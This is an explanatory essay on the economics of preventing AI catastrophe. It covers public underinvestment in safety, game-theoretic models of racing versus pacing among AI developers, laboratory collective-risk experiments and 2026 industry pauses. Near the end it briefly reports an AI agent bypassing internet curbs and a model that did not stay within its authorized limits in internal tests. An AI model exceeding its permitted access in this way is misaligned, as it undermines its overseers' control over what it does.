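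Even a total of several billion dollars would be small beside the $285.9 billion that private investors put into AI in the United States in 2025 (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026). That investment is close to 1% of US GDP, so at the lower end of Jones's range, Americans would spend about as much on making AI safe as investors spend on building it.

### Two shortfalls

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, estimates what the United States would gain from a specific list of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the measures to cost the country less than $400 billion over a decade, with at most $10 billion of that for AI, and to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Even at $7 million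 per life, and after heavy discounting because the benefit comes later, this reduction in risk is worth $646 billion to Americans. About 80% of the benefit goes to people alive today. The 0.1-point figure is a judgment, though they consider it conservative.

If a measure with the same effect cost $1 trillion, the United States would not buy it alone, but a coalition that shared the cost would benefit. By the same method, a small country of 5 million people that valued a life at half the American figure would gain about $5 billion from the whole list, so it would pay for very little of the list by itself.

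Large countries therefore spend less on safety than would be best for their own citizens, and even that amount would fall short of what is best for the world. Free riding, as in the ten-state example, explains the second shortfall. An international agency can help countries share costs, but it cannot replace a government's own decision to fund measures whose benefits to its citizens already exceed their cost.

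Asteroid defence suggests that the first shortfall is real and not limited to AI. Chevalier estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion to halve the risk from asteroids, which would be expected to save about 4,000 American lives over ten years. This implies that the government valued each life at about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark she takes from Jones. The technology works, and only 9% of American adults in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not do this work. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing. Chevalier sees signs of free riding in this pattern, but free riding cannot explain why American spending falls so far below a benchmark that counts only American lives.

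### Why governments and firms spend less than they should

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, gave five reasons for underinvestment in reducing extinction risk in his May 2026 Giblin lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). Future people have no say, countries free ride on one another, innovators profit more from dangerous capabilities than from defences, the risk is uncertain, and prevention wins few votes. Leigh combines these into a single gap between the social and private benefits of reducing the risk. Separating them helps when designing an agency, because they have different remedies.

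**Disagreement about the risk** could explain why governments reject spending on Jones's scale. Leigh points out that insurers can price house fires because they have long records, but there are no such records for extinction. He cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The survey asked about long-run outcomes, so these figures cannot directly replace Jones's 1% for the next decade. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that work such as Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without considering its incentives to help or harm them. But a US government that rejects a $10 billion programme on these grounds has to believe that the programme would lower the risk by less than 3 in a million. To believe that, it must be very confident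 either that the danger is tiny or that research cannot reduce it.

Short political horizons are probably a more important reason for small budgets. A government that prevents a disaster has nothing to show for it, as Leigh notes, and a single voter gains almost nothing from studying the risk. But a leader who thinks only about the next four years still counts 40% of a danger spread evenly over ten, so the lack of credit for success may matter more than impatience. In September 2025 Chevalier observed that Congress and the president had kept up asteroid defence in their 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

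**Unborn beneficiaries** greatly increase what is at stake. Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that an existential catastrophe would be so bad mainly because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Those people cannot vote or bargain, so their interests count only as far as living people care about them. Philosophers disagree about whether extinction would wrong only people who already exist or would also destroy the value of all the good lives that would have followed.

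Shulman and Thornley think the argument from future lives is too demanding for a democracy. It would require extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, such as deep cuts to pensions and medical care to pay for underground refuges. The argument also cannot explain the first shortfall, because Jones's baseline gives future people no weight, and most of the benefit Shulman and Thornley calculate goes to people alive today.

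Limited liability affects firms more than governments. Even a firm worth $1 trillion could pay for only about 0.03% of the $3,400 trillion loss from the deaths of all Americans. Safety research also has high upfront costs and benefits that spill over to competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that governments could require AI firms to buy insurance from a mutual insurer, which the firms would own together. In effect, they would have to join a common research venture. This could correct some of the firms' incentives, but governments may hesitate to impose the requirement if they expect it to slow their own firms while foreign rivals press ahead.

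## Work out when rivals will race and when they will hold back

Even a well-funded safety programme does little good if AI developers race ahead of it. Racing means developing AI at full speed, while pacing means limiting its capability to what safety work can support. In the ten-state example, each state did better by refusing to pay, whatever the others did. A race may have the same structure, or both sides may prefer to stop if each can count on the other to do the same. The structure of the race determines whether an agency needs penalties, reliable information or a bargain over who goes first.

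### Three games from one rivalry

Suppose two states each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 60. If only one races, it gets 100 and its rival gets 20. If both race, neither pulls ahead and each gets 60. But racing may end in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. A state that races alone at a 10% risk of disaster therefore has an expected payoff of 90 instead of 100.

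In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the state's own expected payoff and the second is its rival's. If the risk is 10% when one state races and 20% when both do, the states face a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 60, 60 | 18, 90 |
| State races | 90, 18 | 48, 48 |

Racing is better by 30 whatever the rival does, so both states race and get 48 when they could have had 60.

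If racing is much more dangerous, with a 50% risk whether one state races or both do, the result is an assurance game:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| State races | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

If its rival holds back, a state gets 60 by holding back too and 50 by racing. If its rival races, the state gets 30 by racing too and 10 by holding back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone. Holding back is the better choice for a state that is more than two-thirds sure its rival will do the same.

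Now suppose that one racer is fairly safe but two are not, with a 10% risk if one state races and 80% if both do. This is a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 60, 60 | 18, 90 |
| State races | 90, 18 | 12, 12 |

Each state would like to race alone, but if its rival is certain to race, it would rather hold back and get 18 than race too and get 12. Each therefore has a reason to convince the other that nothing will stop it from racing, for instance by committing money to data centres years in advance. Inspections would not help much, because a state that races wants its rival to know.

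Two comparisons determine which game the states are playing. If its rival holds back, a state does better by racing when the risk from a single racer is below 40%. If its rival races, a state does better by racing too, unless a second racer makes disaster much more likely. In the last table, the risk with two racers has to exceed 70% before a state would rather hold back. If racing is the worse choice in both cases, both states hold back without an agreement. The size of the prize also matters. If a lone racer got only 65 and its rival 50, the risks in the first table would produce an assurance game.

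*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses a more detailed version in which two states compete to build superintelligence. Each either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Both states pause if they consider a loss of control bad enough. Both race if they fear it less than a rival's victory, especially when they are close to level. Between these extremes, they play an assurance game in some cases, while in others a cautious leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. A mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains a smaller advantage, and when there is moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

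The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. But its main result is only that a pause can serve a state's own interests if the state sees the danger as large enough. The paper does not establish whether today's governments do.

Some company leaders have described their situation as an assurance game. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange.

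### What earlier models found

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first formal models of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When *µ* is high, capability matters more to winning than skimping on safety does. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

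If none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity therefore reduces safety. The following probabilities of disaster come from the model's formulas with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
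| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team cuts corners to compensate if it knows it is weak, or to stay ahead if it sees a rival close behind. An agency could therefore increase the risk by telling members about one another's progress, which would be part of its job. Halving the enmity between two fully informed teams lowers the risk from 42% to 23%.

This result depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. States compete less when they learn that one is far ahead, but cut back sharply on safety when they learn they are level. If luck plays a large part, the first effect outweighs the second, and openness about rivals is safer than secrecy. Openness is more dangerous only when a small lead almost guarantees victory.

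Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the American missile programme of the late 1950s. US officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and hurried to build missiles. By the time they discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example shows how secrecy could drive a race, but it does not test the model, because secrecy could have the opposite effect in other cases.

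Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, study a population of developers who copy whichever strategies are succeeding. Unsafe developers work *s* times as fast as safe ones (here *s* is speed, not safety), but lose everything with probability *p*. When one large prize at the end matters more than income along the way, the model has two thresholds:

1. If everyone is unsafe, competitors earn *s* times as much per round as safe ones would, but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Developers as a group therefore do better if everyone is safe when *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.
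2. An unsafe developer also takes the whole prize from a safe competitor. Safe conduct therefore tends to spread only when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, regulation helps when the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%. In that range, safety is better for the group but unsafe conduct spreads. Below 33%, Han and colleagues think regulation could do harm by slowing innovation. That conclusion does not apply to existential risk, because their measure of welfare counts only the developers' winnings and so can make a 30% chance of disaster look acceptable.

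If the final prize is very distant, safe conduct does better in the model, and the main danger is too much caution. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) that unsafe conduct is also less common when a few developers have many more connections than the rest. This could let a regulator influence the whole population by concentrating on a few firms.

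Making a technology safer can make a race to deploy it more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, considers two states that can deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt carries a disaster risk below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits. Above 20%, there is one in which both wait. Reducing the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall probability of disaster, because both states would then deploy.

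Stafford and colleagues also find that a capable laggard with a bitter rival may cut corners to catch up. In that case, helping the laggard could make everyone safer. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such help as a pact in which the leader shares some technical knowledge and the laggard gives up one line of development.

### Fudenberg and Koh's model

In most of these models, developers cannot respond when a rival slows down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, allow them to respond at every moment. Their model has four parts:

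1. **Capability.** Each of two firms chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Firm *i*'s capability, *A*ᵢ, is the sum of its past progress.
2. **Safety.** A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.
3. **Disaster.** There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. If the hazard rate is a constant *λ*, the probability of disaster within time *t* is 1 − e^(−*λt*).
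4. **Profit.** Firm *i* earns profit at the rate exp(*αA*ᵢ − *βA*ⱼ), where *A*ⱼ is its rival's capability. Its own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Suppose that *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and the firms discount future profits at a rate *r* of 3. These values come from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, but the hazard here is constant to simplify the arithmetic. One unit of progress multiplies a firm's profit by about 7.4 and cuts its rival's by 63%.

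Both firms start level, exactly on the threshold. If they pace, they advance at speed *g* and never face a disaster. Each firm's future profits are then worth

1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) = 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40

where 1 is the value of earning the initial rate of profit for one unit of time. If both race, profits grow faster but may end at any moment, so they are worth

1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*) = 1/(2 + *λ*)

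If both firms race instead of pacing, the growth rate of their profits rises by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), but they face a hazard of *λ*. Both are therefore better off pacing together when *λ* exceeds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which is 0.5 here. When *λ* exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 1.0 here, a firm in the lead does better by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing.

| Hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can be an equilibrium |
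|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.435 | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.370 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.3125 | Pacing only |

The last column covers strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the safety threshold. If the hazard grows as firms move further above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard rate at which racing would be worth the same.

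At a hazard of 0.3, both firms make more money if they both race than if they both pace, so they have no cooperation problem with each other. If they race forever, a disaster will eventually happen, after 3.3 units of time on average. But with a discount rate of 3, a dollar that far in the future is worth less than a hundredth of a cent today. The public has good reason to want pacing, but governments would have to impose it because an industry agreement would not bring it about.

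### Why racing can continue when both firms prefer pacing

At a hazard of 0.7, each firm would get 0.40 from joint pacing and 0.370 from racing. Racing can still continue because neither firm can bring about joint pacing alone.

If the firms are level and only one slows down, the other sets the frontier. The risk stays the same, and the firm that slowed down loses profit. A firm with a small lead can remove the risk by pacing, but only until its rival catches up. Slowing from full speed to 0.5 reduces the growth rate of its profit by (1 − *g*)*α*, or 1.0, and removes a hazard of only 0.7. If its rival slowed down too, the leader would get back (1 − *g*)*β*, or 0.5, because a slower rival takes less of its profit. The net loss would then be 0.5, which is worth accepting to avoid a hazard of 0.7.

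Whether to race therefore depends on the rival's expected response, as in the assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a leader slightly ahead of a rival that always races. The leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it paces until its rival catches up and then races again, and 0.3448 if it races from the start.

At a hazard of 1.2, the leader would slow down even against a rival that always races, because avoiding the risk for a while is worth more to it than the profit growth it would give up. An agreement among self-interested firms can change the outcome most in the range between the two cutoffs.

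If firms are level with each other but have already passed the threshold, they have to pause at some risk until safety catches up. At a hazard of 0.7, the model's formulas imply that pausing is worthwhile only if the wait is shorter than about 0.07 units of time. If the wait is longer, both firms would rather keep racing, even though they would have preferred pacing had they started on the threshold. Creating an agency early could therefore matter more than giving it extensive powers later.

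Faster safety progress makes pacing more attractive. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.7. But this result depends on risk jumping at the threshold. If risk rises gradually from zero, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

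Some kinds of safety work can backfire, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues. Research that advances the threshold lets firms pace at a higher speed, but research that only lowers the hazard of being above the threshold can encourage racing. Cutting that hazard from 1.2 to 0.7 would make racing an equilibrium again, and cutting it to 0.3 would rule out permanent pacing.

### How long progress can stay hidden

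In the analysis so far, each firm can always see its rival's capability. In practice, firms build AI models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, *L*, between building a model and deploying it. A model earns profit, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm deploys it.

The firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one breaks the agreement. With a lag, a firm that cheats builds up a lead before its rival can react. Its rival notices when the first secretly built model appears, but needs another *L* to deploy its own response. The cheat's gain at a hazard of 0.7 can be worked out as follows, counting time from that first deployment:

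1. For a period *L*, the cheat's deployed models improve at full speed while its rival's improve at 0.5. Its profit grows at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. After subtracting this from the discount rate and adding the hazard, the value of its future profits shrinks at 3 − 1.5 + 0.7 = 2.2. This period is worth (1 − e^(−2.2*L*))/2.2.
2. After that, both firms race, and the same calculation gives a rate of 3 − 1 + 0.7 = 2.7. The cheat keeps a lead of 0.5*L*, which multiplies its profit by e^(0.5*L*). This period is worth e^(0.5*L*) × e^(−2.7*L*)/2.7, or e^(−2.2*L*)/2.7.
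3. The total value of cheating is *B*(*L*) = 1/2.2 − (1/2.2 − 1/2.7)e^(−2.2*L*), or about 0.4545 − 0.0842e^(−2.2*L*).
4. Cheating is worth the same as pacing when *B*(*L*) = 0.40. This requires e^(−2.2*L*) = 0.0545/0.0842 = 0.648, so *L* = 0.434/2.2, or about 0.197.

The firms can therefore sustain pacing if the lag is no longer than about 0.20 units of time. Cheating is worth 0.370 with no lag, the same as joint racing, and 0.427 with a lag of 0.5, which is more than pacing is worth. The same method gives the longest tolerable lag at other hazards.

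| Hazard | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag |

An agency would need to detect cheating fastest when pacing is only slightly better than racing. At hazards of 1.0 or more, rivals can still pace however long the detection lag is, but they may race instead. Fudenberg and Koh find that whenever there is a lag, joint racing is also an equilibrium at every hazard.

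The tolerable lag of 0.20 is hard to convert into months because the example's unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to multiply its profit by 7.4 if its rival stands still. If that takes a year, the tolerable lag is about ten weeks. But the discount rate of 3 would then make a dollar next year worth only five cents today, and a real firm would be far more patient than that. An agency would need realistic values for all the parameters before it could set an inspection schedule this way. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the lag.

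This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous. But the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to one another afterwards, so knowing a rival's capability only helps them calculate how much safety to sacrifice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, information lets a firm respond if its rival breaks an agreement. An agency might get much of this benefit by confirming that each member is within the agreed limit, without publishing exactly how capable each one is.

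Fast detection is not enough if the firms distrust each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop development permanently but suspect that their rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If trust is intermediate, they may stop immediately or race to disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

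Better monitoring can make things worse at intermediate levels of trust. When a firm knows it will soon see its rival stop, it is tempted to wait for confirmation before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. Early stopping becomes possible again when detection is fast enough. A modest improvement in inspections could therefore backfire, but an agency might avoid this by having both sides stop on an agreed date.

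### What the model leaves out

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that the firms lose only their profits in a disaster. If they also counted human lives, they would have more reason to pace. Suppose the hazard is 0.3 and each firm counts an extra loss of 0.38 from a disaster, roughly the value of the firm. Pacing together would then be worth about as much as racing together. Governments that care about their citizens should therefore be more willing to pace than the firms in the model.

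**More than two players** would probably make racing more likely, because an agreement has to satisfy every firm that could take the lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' results, the risk is higher with five teams than with two in every row of the table. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the same total resources are divided among more firms, the firms shift resources from safety towards speed. But having more firms does not necessarily prevent cooperation, since the upper limit on how far firms race in *Racing to Ruin* also applies to more than two firms, provided that each can see immediately when another stops.

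**If safety depends on effort**, firms could become either more or less likely to race. In the model, safety advances at a fixed speed and requires no effort from the firms. In reality, firms may free ride on one another's safety research. If that reduced *g* from 0.5 to 0.25, the cutoffs would rise to 0.75 and 1.5, and a hazard of 0.7 would support only racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar effect when the losing state's precautions also matter, because each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets less of the benefit. But firms that slow down could move staff and computing power into safety research, which would raise *g*. Without a rule requiring this, free riding would probably have the larger effect.

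**Disagreement about risk** generally pushes towards racing, because the more optimistic firm can block an agreement. Suppose one firm puts the hazard at 0.7 and the other puts it at 0.3. The first expects to gain 0.030 from pacing and the second expects to lose 0.035, so the first could not pay the second enough to slow down and still come out ahead. If the optimist's estimate were 0.4, its expected loss would be only 0.017, and a payment could work. Trusted evidence about the danger could therefore be as valuable as evidence about compliance, but only if it persuaded the optimist. Evidence that the hazard was low would strengthen both firms' reasons to race.

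The model also assumes that neither firm can win permanently, and that both keep earning profits according to their capabilities. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, and concludes that racing is the only rational strategy even when everyone shares the existential risk. If governments believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate all the others, they may race at levels of hazard that would make Fudenberg and Koh's firms slow down. An agreement would then have to reduce what the winner stands to gain, for example by guaranteeing the other members a share of the benefits.

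## Compare the models with how people and firms behave

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model calculate their payoffs correctly and always know where the safety threshold lies. Real people often do neither. Researchers have run experiments in which people play similar games for money, and in 2026 several AI firms had to decide whether to press on or slow down. The experiments are well controlled, but the players are ordinary volunteers and the sums are small. There is no control group for the 2026 decisions, though they were made by the kind of firms the model describes.

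### Paying to avoid a shared disaster

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it did not, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing all of it, depending on the group. The students knew this probability from the start, and ten groups played at each level.

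An equal share of the target was €20, so the members of a successful group kept €20 each on average. The table compares this with what they could expect to keep if nobody paid.

| Risk if the group misses the target | Expected money left if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Failing to cooperate did not hurt the groups at 10%, because they were better off ignoring the danger. The groups at 90% had a strong reason to cooperate, but half of them still fell short. An agency could face both problems. It would have to coordinate the governments that fear a catastrophe, and it would get little from those that consider the risk too small to justify cooperating, unless it changed their estimate.

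### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's students knew that €120 was enough. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) examined what happens when players do not know how much is enough. The experiment divided 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If a group bought too few chips, each member lost €15 in half of the groups and a random amount between €10 and €20 in the other half.

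For 20 groups, the threshold was 150 chips. For the other 20, the spin of a wheel set it between 100 and 200 after everyone had contributed. Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

When the threshold is 150, an equal share is 15 chips. If the other nine members buy their shares, a student who stops at 14 saves €1 and loses €15. Nobody gains by buying less than their share when the others buy theirs, so this is an assurance game.

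When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student. With the €0.05 payment, a €1 chip returns €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the ten-state example. If all ten students bought every chip, each would finish with €30, compared with €16 if nobody bought any. But any one student could gain €8 by not buying the €1 chips while the others bought theirs.

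| | Threshold known | Threshold unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that avoided disaster | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Average pledge per student | 14–15 chips | about 16 chips |
| Average number of chips a group bought | 151–156 | 77–80 |
| Students who bought fewer chips than they had pledged | 2% | 75–82% |

Students who did not know the threshold pledged slightly more than the others, then delivered about half of what they had pledged. Their questionnaire answers suggest that they used proposals to motivate other people. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. For an agency, this means that governments might cooperate without agreeing on how bad an AI catastrophe would be, as long as they agreed on what would cause it.

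Uncertainty about the threshold harms cooperation less when the range is narrower. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, repeated the game with narrower ranges. No group succeeded when the threshold lay between 140 and 160, but four out of ten did when it lay between 145 and 155. The payoffs explain the difference. In the wider range, one chip removes five percentage points of risk and returns €0.80 to its buyer, less than the chip costs. In the narrower range, it removes ten points and returns €1.55. A selfish player gains by buying the last chips once the range is narrower than about 16 chips, or roughly a tenth of the threshold.

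Better science could in principle narrow the range of possible thresholds in time for people to act. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested the effect of narrowing it in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. They had 240 people play Milinski's game with dollars, in groups of six. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the groups that knew only the range received a warning that narrowed it.

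| What the group knew | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 | 9 of 10 |
| $0–$240 throughout | 3 of 10 |
| $84–$156 from halfway | 4 of 10 |
| $108–$132 from halfway | 7 of 10 |

The precise warning seems to have helped, although with only ten groups in each condition, the improvement over no warning was not statistically significant. Just two of the ten groups that received it paid the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety.

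For AI, the range is far wider than a tenth. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that there is no agreed measure of either AI systems' capabilities or society's capacity to control them, so nobody can calculate the gap between the two. Nobody can give reliable odds for different thresholds either, whereas the students knew how the wheel worked. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that cooperation suffered especially badly when players did not know even the odds. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can see the threshold, so pacing is probably harder in reality.

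An agency could set its own limit, such as a cap on the compute that a developer may use to train a model. But the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's game also proposed targets, and they lost nothing by missing one unless that caused the disaster. An agency's limit would therefore need a penalty that applies even when no disaster follows. In the game, a fine of more than €0.80 for each missing chip would have made the expensive chips worth buying.

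*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that messages between players also improved results by keeping cooperative people going after setbacks, but had no effect on genuine free riders.

### A race in the laboratory

In these games, people pay for protection, whereas AI firms also compete with one another. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played online in pairs. Each player represented a company in a race for "technological supremacy". Each round, players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 units of money,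 worth £2.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90% for a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round, and proportionally lower for one who had chosen it in fewer. The last two columns of the table show each player's expected earnings over nine rounds, the average length the rules imply.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Earnings if both always choose Safe | Earnings if both always choose Unsafe |
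|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 |

At the highest risk, two players who always chose Unsafe would earn nearly 90% less than two who always chose Safe, but participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at 90% risk than at 60%, and that their attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10% condition later, with a different mix of nationalities. Participants chose Unsafe more often in that condition, but the difference was not statistically significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

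The clearest pattern is that people copied their rivals. In one regression, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This result came from an exploratory analysis, so another experiment needs to confirm it. But it fits an assurance game, and it suggests that reliable reports of a rival's restraint could lead others to show restraint too.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often mainly after rounds in which both players had played safe, and that result was barely statistically significant. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was the opposite.

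The experiment also differs from an AI race in who gets hurt. Only the winner could suffer a setback, so a reckless player did not endanger the rival or anyone else. In a race with existential risk, a disaster would kill the loser too. This gives rivals more reason to hold back together, but it also lets each impose risks on the other. Since every participant had a competitor, the experiment cannot show how much competition increased unsafe behaviour.

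### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in a February 2026 rewrite. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles how some players copied their rivals, and it fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a firm that slows down while level with a rival loses profit without reducing the risk. But a firm that only wanted to keep selling new models would have made the same change.

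More than 1,300 computer scientists have signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Fudenberg and Koh report that it urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The signatories were asking for the means to slow down later, and signing required little sacrifice from them.

Firms did stop some of their work after the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the first two pauses in the table below. The Press Trust of India reported the third in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

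| Firm and date of announcement | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Training of its latest models for deployment, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, by 25 September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |

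All three pauses were unilateral, in that neither firm made its pause conditional on a rival's. The first two seem to have done little harm to the firms' competitive positions. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later. On 7 September the two models shared first place in the model ranking by the company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead by the end of the month, but it had launched on 22 September, so the third pause, by OpenAI, cannot explain that lead. OpenAI gave up more when it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

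These pauses show that a leading firm will stop for a few weeks without a treaty. They provide little evidence about whether it would stop for a year, which would give rivals time to overtake it.

In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he had become convinced that investing in safety was not enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly. Common Dreams, a progressive opinion site, quotes the replies. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed to the right path. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to match one commitment, to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees.

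Altman's promise could matter because inside evaluators could shorten the time a firm can hide its progress, but it does not slow anyone down. Barrett and Dannenberg's students also readily endorsed an ambitious target when doing so did not bind them. Other AI executives were less supportive, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

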